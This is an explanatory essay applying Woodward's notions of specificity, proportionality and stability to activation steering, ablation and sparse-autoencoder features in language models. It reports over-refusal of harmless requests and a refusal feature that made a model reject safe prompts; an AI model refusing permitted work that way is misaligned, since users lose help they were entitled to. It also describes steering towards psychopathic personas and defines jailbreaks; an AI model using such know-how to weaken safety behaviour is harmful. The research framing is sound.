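# Specificity, proportionality and stability of causal relations in language models

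## Causes inside a language model, and why they need comparing

Causal relationships can be more or less specific, proportional and stable. The philosopher of science James Woodward brought these three properties together to compare causes, because two factors can both cause an effect while one is much better suited to explaining or controlling it. Woodward (2009) worked out the distinctions for biological examples in *Causation in Biology*, which *Biology & Philosophy* published in 2010.

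A similar need for comparison arises in research on large language models, the neural networks behind systems such as ChatGPT. Researchers can change the numbers inside such a network while it runs, and this often changes its behaviour, even when they choose the change at random. In *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026), random directions, used to push four models towards one of three target tasks, lowered accuracy averaged over 11 tasks by 8 to 33 points. With the simpler of the paper's two steering methods, random directions also modestly improved performance on a few tasks, including the exam questions of the MMLU benchmark. By the ordinary standard of an experiment, each of these directions is a cause of the model's performance, but that is a poor reason to use one of them to explain or control how the model answers exam questions.

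### What it takes to be a cause

Woodward's account of causation, called interventionism, treats causes and effects as variables, which are properties or quantities that can take at least two values, such as whether a person smokes, the charge on a wire, or the share of requests that a model refuses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, "C causes E" is true on this account if and only if some possible intervention on C would change the value of E or its probability distribution. Including probability matters for language models because a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), and the text depends on those probabilities.

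"Intervention" has a stricter meaning here than in everyday speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses the example of a barometer. Falling air pressure lowers the needle and also brings on storms, so the needle helps predict storms, but pushing it down by hand doesn't affect the weather. In Judea Pearl's notation, P(storm | needle low) differs from P(storm), whereas P(storm | do(needle low)) equals P(storm). In a less obvious case, an experimenter gives patients a drug that has no effect of its own. The patients recover better because of the placebo effect, so recovery is correlated with taking the drug even though the drug itself contributes nothing to it.

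To shut out such cases Woodward places four conditions on an intervention I on C with respect to E:

- I alone fixes the value of C, and the usual causes of C lose their hold on it.
- I does not act on E by a route that bypasses C, as the placebo effect does.
- Nothing that causes I affects E by a route that bypasses C.
- I leaves every other cause of E unchanged, except those on the path from I through C to E.

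A hat over a variable, as in Ĉ, marks that an intervention has set its value.

Bourrat (2021), in *Measuring Causal Invariance Formally*, gives the resulting test in its barest form under the name "Minimal Criterion": C is a cause of E if at least one ideal intervention on C changes the value of E. One is enough. C may have a thousand settings of which nearly all make no difference, the change in E may be tiny or unwelcome, and many other things may change along with it. Nor does the dependence have to hold everywhere. How much C matters to E usually depends on the other causes of E, so an effect size always belongs to some set of background conditions B:

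effect of C on E in B = E(Ĉ = c, B) − E(Ĉ = c′, B)

Here the first term is the value E would take if an intervention set C to c in conditions B, and the second is the value E would take if the intervention set C to c′ instead. C counts as a cause of E if the two values differ in at least one such B. As Bourrat points out, we can use this criterion to tell whether a relationship is causal, but not to measure the relationship or rank it against another.

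Oxygen passes the test as a cause of fires, though people rarely cite it as one. A dispute in biology also arises because so many things count as causes. DNA makes a difference to how an organism develops, but so do many other parts of the cell, and defenders of the causal parity thesis conclude that biologists have no good reason to give genes a special place. Woodward's distinctions allow the reply that all of these factors are causes, but of different kinds. Weber (2017), in *Causal Selection vs Causal Parity in Biology*, doubts that this reply succeeds as it stands, because he finds Woodward's notion of specificity too permissive to pick out the causes that biologists pick out. He proposes a further distinction among causes that considers only biologically normal interventions.

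### A language model as a causal system

Millière and Buckner explicitly apply Woodward's account of causation to neural networks in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. The account is easier to apply to neural networks than to brains or cells, because an experimenter with access to a model can read and reset any number in it.

A model of the usual kind, a transformer, takes in text as a sequence of tokens and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position it computes an activation, which is a vector of numbers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write the computation as a chain:

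a⁽⁰⁾ = x,  a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) for l = 1, …, L,  y = a⁽ᴸ⁾

where x is the input, f⁽ˡ⁾ the operation of layer l, and y the output. Within one pass through the network, a change to an activation halfway up can reach the output only through the layers above it, and everything below stays as it was. (Once the model has produced a token, that token joins the input for the next pass, so in a longer answer the consequences of a change also come back in at the bottom.) The activation, or some aspect of it, plays the part of C. E is whatever aspect of the output interests the researcher, such as the rate of refusals.

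The simplest intervention adds a vector to the activation h at a chosen layer:

h ← h + αw

The vector w is the steering vector. The steering coefficient α sets how hard it pushes and, through its sign, whether it pushes along w or against it. The model's trained weights stay as they are. To obtain w, a researcher needs two sets of prompts that contrast in the relevant respect, for instance requests that the model refuses and requests that it answers. The researcher records the activations on both sets and subtracts one average from the other:

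w = (mean of h over the first set) − (mean of h over the second set)

In an invented example with two numbers per activation, polite prompts average (3, 1) and rude prompts average (1, 1). The difference in means is w = (2, 0), so steering with α = 0.5 turns an activation of (1, 4) into (2, 4). More elaborate methods still use a difference in means. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) first uses a random nonlinear map to lift the activations into a space with more dimensions, then takes the difference in means there, because the classes may differ in ways that the ordinary mean difference misses.

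A second intervention takes something away. Ablation in its oldest form disables single neurons or groups of them. This is a blunt tool, as Millière and Buckner explain, because a network usually spreads information about one property over many neurons and uses each neuron for several properties. A network can even represent more properties than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, a phenomenon with the name "superposition". Researchers therefore often remove a direction. If u is a vector of length one along that direction, the operation is

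h ← h − (u·h)u

and in the invented example, with u = (1, 0), it turns (1, 4) into (0, 4). Iterative nullspace projection is a more thorough version. A researcher trains a simple linear classifier to read some property off the activations, say whether a noun is singular or plural, and projects out the direction that the classifier relies on. A second classifier then looks for whatever trace of the property remains, and the procedure repeats. If the model's predictions get worse afterwards, the property probably mattered to them.

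The third common intervention, usually called "activation patching", replaces an activation with one from another input. In Millière and Buckner's example, a researcher runs the model on "The capital of France is" and stores the activations. The researcher then runs it on the same sentence about Germany, and the model answers "Berlin". Finally, the researcher repeats the second run, but replaces one component's activation with the value stored from the first. If the probability of "Paris" rises sharply, that component carries information that the model uses in its answer.

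These operations meet Woodward's conditions to different degrees. Replacement meets them for the activation itself, because the earlier layers no longer influence the component that the researcher overwrites. Addition falls short of the first condition, because h + αw still varies with the prompt through h. Treating α as the cause solves this, because nothing in the model influences α. The name that a researcher gives to the vector is harder to justify. Suppose that the refused requests in the contrast sets are mostly about chemistry and the others mostly about cooking. The vector then represents chemistry as well as refusal, and adding it is rather like giving the ineffective drug, because the behaviour may change without going through the variable the researcher meant to change. Joshi and colleagues make a related point about learned representations. If sentiment and topic always change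 together in the data, the method they discuss will not recover either one separately.

Even a clean, successful intervention supports only a modest conclusion. Joshi and colleagues use refusal as an example. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, the two are correlated, but the layer may play no part in producing the refusal. If a researcher changes the activations and the model starts to refuse, then intervening at that point changes refusal under the test conditions. This does not show that the researcher has found the refusal mechanism, or that the result will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts that talk a model out of its safety training).

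Experiments with steering vectors support this caution. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) compared vectors from seven types of prompt. All seven had a net effect in the intended direction and so pass the minimal test, but the effect varied widely between samples and was often the opposite of the intended one. Part of the explanation is that w is an average, which can hide disagreement among the pairs of prompts used to compute it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that steering succeeded more often when the individual activation differences pointed in much the same direction as their average.

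Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can also supply candidate causes, without contrasting prompts. An SAE is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions while learning to reconstruct activations as sums of a few of them. Each dictionary entry is called an SAE feature, and researchers typically label it with a concept after looking at the texts on which it is active. They can add or remove its direction just as with a steering vector. However, the label needs independent support. SAEs are trained to reconstruct activations sparsely and accurately, and Joshi and colleagues stress that this guarantees neither that the dictionary is unique nor that a feature plays the causal role its label suggests.

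### Three respects in which causes differ

A single behaviour may thus have a steering vector, several SAE features, a set of neurons and an entire layer among its causes. Listing them all would not help much. *Mechanistic?* (2024) describes complete explanations of systems with so many causal pathways as "burdensome and counterproductive". It points to causal abstraction, the theory of when a simpler causal model can faithfully represent a detailed one. Woodward's distinctions help with a related problem, which is how to choose among causes that have all passed the minimal test.

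Specificity is how finely and selectively a cause acts on its effect. Proportionality is the degree to which a description of the cause includes all and only the details that make a difference to the effect. Stability is how well the effect's dependence on the cause holds when background conditions change. For a language model, these conditions include the prompt, the topic, the conversation so far and the model version.

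Woodward built these distinctions partly on older ideas. Specificity goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, who in 2000 proposed that one event influences another when a range of changes to the first would produce a range of changes in the second. Lewis wanted to separate causes from non-causes, whereas Woodward restated the idea in terms of variables and interventions and used it to separate one kind of cause from another. Proportionality comes from Stephen Yablo's work on mental causation in the early 1990s, and stability from Woodward's own earlier work on how sensitive causal claims are to circumstances. Woodward was not writing about neural networks, and no published work appears to apply all three distinctions together to language models, so when a steering experiment is described in these terms, the interpretation is usually not the experimenters' own.

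The word "specificity" is likely to cause confusion because, as *Expanding the causal menu* (2024) notes, Woodward formulates more than one version of it. The version that descends from Lewis, and has attracted the most attention, is range of influence, or how many different states of the effect one can produce by setting the cause to different states. The other version, whose ideal is a cause with only one effect, is more clearly called selectivity. It is the extent to which a cause changes the intended effect and no other. Researchers who edit or steer language models usually mean something close to selectivity when they call a method specific. (A classifier's specificity, its true-negative rate, is a different concept.) A cause can have a wide range of influence without being selective, and the reverse. For example, a hypothetical steering vector that moved a model through ten degrees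 of formality but spoiled its arithmetic would have a wide range and poor selectivity. A vector that only turned refusal on or off would be highly selective despite its narrow range.

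## Specificity as range of influence: switches and dials

Woodward explains range of influence using a radio's on/off switch and tuning dial. Both are causes of hearing the news, because an intervention on either can change what comes out of the loudspeaker. The switch turns the sound on or off, while the dial, as long as the radio is on, lets the listener select among many stations and so gives much finer control over the effect.

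Lewis's original definition of influence, which Weber quotes in full, counts only slight changes to the cause. An example shows why. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first. The bottle would have broken without her throw, because Billy's rock was on its way. But if she had thrown a little earlier or harder, the bottle would have broken a little earlier or differently, while similar changes to Billy's throw would have made no difference.

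Woodward's version, called INF, drops the limit. Roughly, C has INF over E if many states of C each lead to one particular state of E (or nearly so), not too many states of C lead to the same state of E, and most states of E result from some state of C. These links have to hold under interventions. The time and place of the effect should also depend on the time and place of the cause.

Weber points out that INF comes in degrees. A relationship has more INF the more states it connects and the closer it comes to pairing them one to one. When bacteria copy DNA into RNA, the DNA and RNA sequences correspond one to one. The step from RNA to protein is not one to one, because several three-letter codons can stand for the same amino acid, but it still connects an enormous number of RNA sequences to an enormous number of proteins.

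### Measuring range in bits

Griffiths and colleagues (2015) turned INF into a number in *Measuring Causal Specificity*. Their measure relies on entropy, which is the usual measure of uncertainty in information theory. If E has several possible states e with probabilities p(e), its entropy in bits is

H(E) = −Σ p(e) log₂ p(e)

An effect with two equally likely states has an entropy of 1 bit, one with four has 2 bits, and one with eight has 3. If the outcome is certain, the entropy is zero. H(E|Ĉ) is the uncertainty about E that remains, on average, once we know which setting an intervention has given to C. The difference between the two is the mutual information:

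I(E;Ĉ) = H(E) − H(E|Ĉ)

Suppose a researcher has three steering vectors for formality. The researcher tries each vector with four steering coefficients, using each coefficient equally often, and sorts the model's replies into four levels of formality.

| Vector | Effect of the four settings | Uncertainty beforehand, H(E) | Uncertainty left once the setting is known | I(E;Ĉ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
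| Perfect dial | Each setting gives its own level | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Reliable switch | Two settings give the lowest level, two the highest | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Noisy dial | Each setting gives one of two levels at random, and all four levels are equally likely overall | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

The reliable switch and the noisy dial have the same mutual information, but they give the researcher different kinds of control. The switch offers only two levels, but the researcher always gets the chosen one. The noisy dial can produce all four levels, but each setting leaves two possible, and the researcher can't be sure which will occur. To distinguish the two cases, we also need the remaining entropy, H(E|Ĉ), which is 0 bits for the switch and 1 bit for the noisy dial. *On Calcott’s permissive and instructive cause distinction* (Bourrat, 2019) quotes a passage in which Griffiths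 and colleagues explain that mutual information measures how much a cause specifies its effect, and the remaining entropy measures how far the effect is settled once we know the setting.

The result also depends on what we take E to be, which matters for language models because they usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose E is whether a single reply is formal, and the four settings make a formal reply 5%, 35%, 65% and 95% likely. Then I(E;Ĉ) is only about 0.39 bits, and no vector could score above 1 bit, since E has two states. If E is instead the rate of formal replies over a very large number of samples, the same four settings produce four different rates and the score is 2 bits. A steering vector can therefore be a good dial for a model's behaviour across many conversations but a poor one for its behaviour in the next conversation.

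### Which settings count

Both terms of the formula depend on how often the researcher uses each setting. If the perfect dial from the table stays at one setting 97% of the time and at each of the others 1% of the time, its score falls from 2 bits to about 0.24. If it never moves, its score is zero. The vector and the model haven't changed, so I(E;Ĉ) measures both a causal relationship and a pattern of use. Researchers can weight the settings equally to study what a cause could do, or use the actual frequencies to study how much of the observed variation is due to it.

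In Bourrat's radio example, the dial's score depends heavily on how often the radio is on. Suppose the dial has eight stations and the switch is on half the time. The switch scores 1 bit and the dial only 1.5, because the dial makes no difference while the radio is off. With four stations, both score 1 bit. If the radio is always on, the eight-station dial scores 3 bits.

Philosophers of biology disagree over a similar choice. Many cells can cut and rejoin the RNA copy of a gene in different ways, a process called alternative splicing. Griffiths and colleagues observed that, by their measure, actual variation in splicing can be more specific than actual variation in DNA. Weber thinks actual variation is the wrong thing to measure. The precursors of red blood cells make only haemoglobin, so there is no variation in the protein for their genes to account for, yet biologists describe the role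 of genes in these cells just as they do in others.

But if we count every possible variation, too many causes turn out to be specific. Weber's counterexample is transfer RNA, the molecules that bring amino acids to a growing protein. If we could change which amino acid each of these molecules delivers, we could make a vast number of proteins from one unchanged gene. Transfer RNA would then have as much INF as the gene, although biologists treat it as part of the machinery. Weber's solution is to count only biologically normal interventions, which meet two further conditions:

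- The change could also come about through a natural process, such as a mutation or a copying error.
- The organism or cell can survive it.

Changing a gene usually meets both conditions, but changing the transfer RNA does not, because it would also alter all the other proteins in the cell. One could imagine swapping the transfer RNA just long enough to make a single protein, but Weber replies that this does not happen in a living cell.

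Weber's conditions have no established counterpart for language models. One possible counterpart is to call an intervention on an activation normal if some ordinary text could have produced the resulting activation and the model still writes coherently afterwards. The intervention could still be normal if a researcher added a vector by hand, because Weber accepts artificial changes if a natural process could have had the same result.

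Whether to impose such a restriction depends on our purpose. Weber defends his by saying that biologists mostly want to explain how living things stay alive, though he grants that some biological knowledge serves other ends. Researchers who want to explain how a model arrives at its answers have a similar reason to disregard activations that no prompt would produce. If they want to stop the model from explaining how to make a poison, they have much less reason to care whether a prompt could produce the activations, as long as the model still works.

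*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the restriction would exclude much ordinary steering. Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta, questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at layer 28 for each correct answer. The seven averages lie in order around a loop. They fitted a smooth curve through these averages and moved the model from one day to another by two routes, with 50 interventions along each. One route followed the curve, and the other was a straight line between the two days' averages, as in ordinary steering.

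Along the curve, probability passed steadily from each day to the next, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, and near the middle an unrelated token was sometimes more likely than any single day. The same happened with months, letters and people's ages. Wurgaft and colleagues measured how much the model's output probabilities differed from those it produces without intervention, and added this up along each route. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 along the curve and 0.93 along the line. For ages, it was 5.21 and 13.49. On average over the four tasks, the line's total was 2.8 times the curve's.

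They also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would take the model's outputs through the natural sequence. For weekdays, these activations lay much closer to the curve than a straight line does (R² of 0.77 against 0.42). For ages, the match was looser (0.47, against 0.24 for a straight line).

Wurgaft and colleagues don't discuss Woodward or Weber, but their results are relevant to both. The two routes have the same endpoints, but the route through natural activations reaches more of the states in between. So using only normal interventions needn't reduce the range of influence, and may increase it. It is less clear how far this extends beyond cases like weekdays and ages. These have a known order and short answers, so it is easy to find the curve and check whether the model has skipped a step, whereas nobody has a comparable list of the stages between an honest reply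 and a deceptive one.

### What happens as the coefficient grows

Most steering experiments keep to a straight line and vary only α. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) steered the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B towards personas including psychopathy, narcissism and moral nihilism. The model had to answer yes or no when asked if it would say a given statement. As α rose, the probability of the answer that fitted the persona followed an S-shaped curve, rising roughly in proportion to α between −1 and 1 and then levelling off. This pattern held from −3 to 3 for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, but only from −1.5 to 1.5 for moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. It broke down at larger values.

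Bigelow and colleagues also put up to 128 example answers into the prompt, all of them in character, and found that the examples and the steering add up in a simple way:

log-odds of the persona's answer = b + aα + γNᵏ

Here N is the number of examples, and a, b, γ and k are constants fitted to the data. Since k is below 1, each further example adds less than the one before. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with results not used in the fitting. The formula also explains why the range of influence of α depends on the prompt. For example, a setting that adds 2 to the log-odds would raise the probability of the persona's answer from 50% to 88%, but from 98% to only 99.7%. With many examples in the prompt, the probability was already close to its maximum at every strength, so changing α had little effect.

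In a broader study, *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) combine a mathematical analysis with tests on eleven models and twelve concepts, including joy, depression and evil. For each value of α, they sampled 32 replies to each of 12 prompts, and another model judged whether the concept was present. The share of replies with the concept again mostly followed an S-shaped curve. In the exceptions, a punctuation mark became the most likely next token and the text became incoherent.

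Individual words behave differently from the concept as a whole. As α rises, most tokens become more likely, peak and then become less likely, while a few keep rising until the others have little probability left. At α = 200, the most likely next tokens for joy included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter". So the effect saturates if E is whether the text is joyful, but if E is which joyful text the model writes, raising α eventually leaves fewer possibilities.

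When αw is far longer than h, the prompt has almost no effect on the output. A transformer rescales its activations before using them, so the result points almost exactly along w whatever h was. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the scores for the next token then approach fixed values that depend only on the vector and the model's weights. This is the clearest case of an intervention that fails both of the conditions suggested above. Lewis's limit to slight alterations would rule it out, but Woodward's INF does not.

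Text quality begins to suffer long before that point. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured cross-entropy, which is higher the worse a model predicts real text, on a million tokens from the web. In their simplified model of a transformer, the increase for small α is

ΔCE(α) ≈ ½Vα²

where V reflects how unevenly the vector favours some tokens over others. The eleven real models also showed this U-shape around zero, followed by a plateau at large α. The square makes small coefficients attractive. Where the effect on behaviour is roughly proportional to α, as in the middle of the S-shaped curve, halving α halves the effect but cuts the cost to a quarter.

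There is no general value of α at which text becomes unusable:

- *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* describes an earlier experiment by Panickssery and colleagues in which accuracy on MMLU fell by only a couple of percentage points at strengths of 1 and −1, although large strengths spoiled open-ended text.
- *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) combined steering with prompting to control summaries. Quality fell at strengths beyond 1 in either direction when the aim was to focus on a topic, and became unacceptable from 1.5 when the aim was toxicity. For sentiment, small strengths already had a large effect.
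- In *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a vector built from English alone tended to make the text collapse from α = 0.75 in many other languages, while a multilingual vector held up better.

The differences arise partly because α has no fixed unit. It multiplies vectors of different lengths, and the English vector in the multilingual experiment was the longer one. The boundary is also not always sharp. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), human ratings of the text's comprehensibility varied considerably, especially at higher strengths.

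Researchers therefore have to calibrate α for each model and behaviour, and *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found little systematic guidance for this. Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest finding the largest α before the text clearly degenerates, then choosing the value below it that makes the concept most frequent without raising cross-entropy too much. *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (2026), which steers models towards positive or negative content, requires at least 75% of the steered replies to be coherent. The steered text must also shift measurably in the intended direction when the researchers feed it back through the model without the vector. They then use the highest steering strength that passes both tests in both directions.

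The coherence test serves much the same purpose as Weber's condition that the organism survive. Without such a test, broken text can inflate a vector's apparent range. *Steering Under Compression* (2026), which steers models towards longer reasoning, measures length only on answers that didn't fail, because steering towards verbosity can cause more failures, and the failed answers can be unusually long.

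### Triggering a behaviour or specifying its content

Biologists distinguish between permissive and instructive causes. In an embryo, the developing eye sends an instructive signal that makes the neighbouring tissue form a lens, whereas the material that holds the cells in place is permissive. A textbook analogy that Bourrat quotes likens instructive causes to a book's reviewers, who can change what it says, and permissive causes to its printer, without whom it couldn't appear. Woodward suggested that instructive causes might differ from permissive ones by being more specific.

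The philosopher Brett Calcott disagrees. If we simply compare scores, the eight-station dial scores only slightly higher than the switch, and the four-station dial scores no higher, even though in both cases the dial selects the programme and the switch only permits it. Calcott prefers to hold one cause fixed and see what happens to the other. The eight-station dial scores 3 bits with the switch on and zero with it off, so the switch is distinctive because it controls whether the dial has any influence.

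Bourrat replies that Calcott has overlooked half of Woodward's account. Besides range, he measures how close each cause comes to a one-to-one relationship with its effect, and he calls a cause permissive if it scores lower than its rivals on both. This allows a direct comparison after all, but by Bourrat's own calculation the dial needs about ten stations before one of the two causes scores lower on both measures. It seems implausible that we must count the stations to know which cause selects the programme. Calcott (2019), in *Further Clarification on Permissive and Instructive Causes*, objects that Bourrat gives no good reason to think his measure tracks what interests biologists. Bourrat defends it in *Being Precise about Precision and One-to-one Specificity* (2019).

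Calcott's procedure is more informative for steering, because a steered reply always has at least two causes, the vector and the prompt. For example, a vector might make a model refuse every question in the same words. If there are eight equally common questions, each with its own answer, the choice of question provides 3 bits of information about the reply when the vector is off and none when it is on. The vector acts like the radio's switch, because it has a large effect but contributes almost nothing to the content of the answers.

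The experiments with personas also support the idea that the model supplies the content. Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as raising the prior probability of a concept the model already has, and suggest that no amount of steering would help if the model lacked the concept. This might explain why they saw no clear effect in some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, though they mention other explanations too. The in-character answer was "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a vector that merely made the model say yes more often would have had no net effect. The vector made the persona more likely, but the model had to rely on what it had learned to respond to each statement as the persona would.

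But steering can also be instructive. In Wurgaft and colleagues' weekday experiment, the inserted activation determined which day the model named. The model already knew all seven days, but the activation still selected among them, as a radio dial selects among existing programmes. The range of influence depends on what the researcher varies. The coefficient of a single vector mostly sets how likely or how pronounced one behaviour is. The choice of vector, or of the activation to insert, has a far wider range, because there are as many options as there are distinct contents that the model can represent. For example, adjusting the coefficient of a psychopathy vector can make that persona appear more or less often, but getting a different persona requires a different vector.

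## Specificity as selectivity: changing one behaviour and not others

A cause can give us fine control over one thing while disturbing many others. Woodward's second sense of specificity concerns these other effects. The ideal is one cause with one effect. In *Specificity of association in epidemiology*, Blanchard (2022) states this as X being the only cause of Y, and Y the only effect of X, within a specified range of variables. Selectivity is the second condition, that X has no effect in that range other than Y. Other causes of Y may make it harder to keep Y where we want it, but this difficulty isn't a side effect of changing X.

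Woodward discusses the psychiatrist Kenneth Kendler's example of a hypothetical gene that causes an intellectual disability severe enough to prevent a person from learning to speak. The gene causes muteness, but not selectively, because it also affects many other abilities. A gene that affected only speech would be close to the ideal of a selective cause. Some infectious diseases also come close to this ideal. Koch's postulates, the nineteenth-century rules for identifying the microbe behind a disease, assume that each microbe causes one disease and that each disease has one microbe. Smoking is at the other extreme because it causes several cancers, heart disease and much else.

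A cause's range of influence is separate from how much information it carries about any one effect, as measured by mutual information. The dose of a steroid carries a lot of information about inflammation, but also about blood sugar, bones and sleep. The switch on a reading lamp carries one bit of information about the light and almost none about anything else.

An intervention can also meet all of Woodward's conditions without being selective, because they allow C itself to have any number of further effects.

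### Why directions interfere

Selectivity is hard to achieve in a language model partly because of superposition. When the directions for two concepts overlap, pushing the model's activations along one also moves them along the other.

Take two concepts, formality and politeness, and let u and v be their directions, each of length one, with an angle θ between them. The model's reading for politeness is v·h. If a researcher steers along u, the reading becomes

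v·(h + αu) = v·h + α cos θ

so the unwanted shift in politeness is α times the cosine of the angle. In an invented example with u = (1, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), the cosine is 0.6, and steering towards formality with α = 5 also raises politeness by 3. If the directions were at right angles, the cosine would be zero and politeness would stay where it was.

The researcher can remove the overlap by subtracting from u its component along v:

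u′ = u − (u·v)v = (0.64, −0.48)

Steering along u′ leaves the politeness reading unchanged, but each unit of α now raises formality by only 0.64. To get the original effect, the researcher must increase α from 5 to about 7.8, which moves the activation a distance of 6.25 instead of 5. Protecting more concepts increases these amounts further. Once the protected concepts include as many independent directions as the activation has dimensions, steering in any direction changes at least one of them.

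How much overlap is unavoidable? For d directions of length one in m dimensions, a result known as the Welch bound implies that the average squared cosine between different directions is at least

(d − m) / (m(d − 1))

Three directions in a plane give a squared cosine of 1/4, which means angles of 60 degrees at best. But 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions give only about 0.0009, or a typical cosine of 0.03. A push with α = 5 would shift each of the other readings by about 0.15. Each shift is small, but the squares of all 9,999 add up to about nine times the square of the intended push. Their effect on behaviour depends on how strongly the later layers respond to many slight changes at once.

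Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, tried to reduce the overlap by training. They first derived an upper limit, in a simplified linear model, on the gap between a perfectly isolated intervention and the real one. The part of this limit that comes from the intervention is proportional to

δ²(d − 1)μ

where δ is the size of the push and μ the average squared cosine between directions. Doubling the push can therefore quadruple the interference, while halving μ halves it.

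They then took an SAE with 65,536 features and trained it further with a penalty on overlapping directions. They inserted it halfway up Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, so that all information had to pass through it. They kept the SAE's dictionary fixed and fine-tuned the model around it on mathematics problems. The features overlapped less as the penalty increased and most when there was none, so training without the penalty had not moved them towards right angles. The penalty did not reduce accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

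To test interventions, Miller and colleagues found 12 features for men's first names and chose 30 word problems about men. Whenever the feature for one name became active, they switched it off and added the feature for another, which gave 3,960 combinations. The new name appeared in 74.9% of the answers with the strictest penalty and 62.2% without a penalty, and the model solved the problems about equally well in both cases. In a separate trial, they replaced the "Mike" feature with one for texts about aquariums. The model called the man Aquaman and still correctly calculated that he writes 624 pages a year.

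The rise from 62.2% to 74.9% means that the intended change succeeded more often, but it isn't evidence of fewer side effects. To assess those, Miller and colleagues measured how much of the original answer reappeared, in the same order, after the intervention. The strictest penalty raised this share only from 76.3% to 77.3%, and the two milder penalties lowered it to 74.6% and 73.0%. The arithmetic was also easy to preserve because, as they acknowledge, the answer to such a problem doesn't depend on the man's name. Because they had to retrain the model, their method offers a way to build one that is easier to control selectively, but doesn't provide a selective cause in an existing model.

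### Off-target effects of SAE features

Overlap between directions predicts side effects, but not which behaviours will change. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was one of the first broad attempts to find out, using Claude 3 Sonnet. The company's researchers had earlier amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and found that the model then talked about the bridge. For the new study, they chose 29 features related to social bias and political ideology and steered with each at strengths from −20 to 20. They ran every test on every feature, including tests that seemed unrelated to the feature's label.

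At steering strengths between −5 and 5, none of the 29 features reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU much, but beyond that range accuracy fell sharply. Steering within this range therefore passed the usual check on general ability, but some features affected biases other than those their labels suggest. Increasing the strength of a feature that is active on discussions of gender bias from −5 to 5 raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50%, as its label suggests, but it also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6%. The feature for immigration changed anti-immigration answers by only 3.9%.

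Anthropic attributes the mismatch to the fact that researchers label features by the texts that activate them, not by their effects. The abortion result also suggests that the concepts are correlated inside the model. Perhaps that feature's direction partly represents a conservative outlook, which would affect answers on both subjects.

Some side effects were welcome. Features for neutrality and for presenting multiple perspectives lowered bias scores in all nine categories of one test. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%. Woodward anticipates such cases with the example of smoking. Because nearly all of its many effects are bad, smoking is an especially good target for anyone who wants to improve public health. An unselective cause is a problem for control only when it has other effects that we want to avoid.

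The study covered 29 features out of millions and tested them with multiple-choice questions, sampling ten answers to each. In a small comparison, changing the prompt had off-target effects similar to those of steering, so the problem may not be unique to steering features.

Later work found side effects in other settings. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) used SAE features to strengthen refusal, but the model also refused more safe prompts and scored lower on tests of factual knowledge and reasoning. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* (2025) returned to social bias. Steering suppressed stereotypes as intended in models that had only been pretrained, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to stereotypes. The difference did not show in overall scores.

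### When selectivity fails under changed inputs

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, examined selectivity more systematically. They call it specificity and divide it into three kinds:

- **General specificity:** the steered model still writes fluently and performs as well as before on unrelated tasks.
- **Control specificity:** behaviour closely related to the target stays the same. For example, a model that has learned to accept more harmless requests should still refuse harmful ones.
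- **Robust specificity:** this related behaviour also survives a change in the inputs, including inputs that someone has designed to defeat it.

Robust specificity combines selectivity with stability. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks. Eight tested general specificity, two at least partly tested control specificity, and none tested robust specificity.

For each kind they compute a difference:

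Δ = m(M′) − m(M)

M is the original model, M′ is the steered model, and m is a score on which higher is better. Δ is the change in m from M to M′. If a model handles 90% of harmful requests safely before steering and 85% afterwards, Δ is −0.05. A perfectly selective intervention would change the score for the target behaviour and leave Δ at zero for everything else.

The first task was to reduce excessive refusal. Models with safety training sometimes refuse harmless requests, such as a question about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering should make the model answer these requests but still refuse harmful ones, in both ordinary and adversarial forms. The general tests were MMLU, GSM8K and a measure of fluency.

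The second task was to stop models from ignoring text in the prompt. Suppose a model remembers that the Arkansas Razorbacks won the 1994 college basketball championship, but the prompt includes a passage that names the Duke Blue Devils as the winners. The steered model should follow the passage. It should still answer from memory if there is no passage, or if the passage is irrelevant, for instance because it names the 1996 champion.

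Goyal and Daumé compared five methods:

- Difference in means works as before, with wanted and unwanted replies as the two contrasting sets.
- A linear probe is a classifier that learns to tell the two sets of activations apart, and its weights serve as the steering vector.
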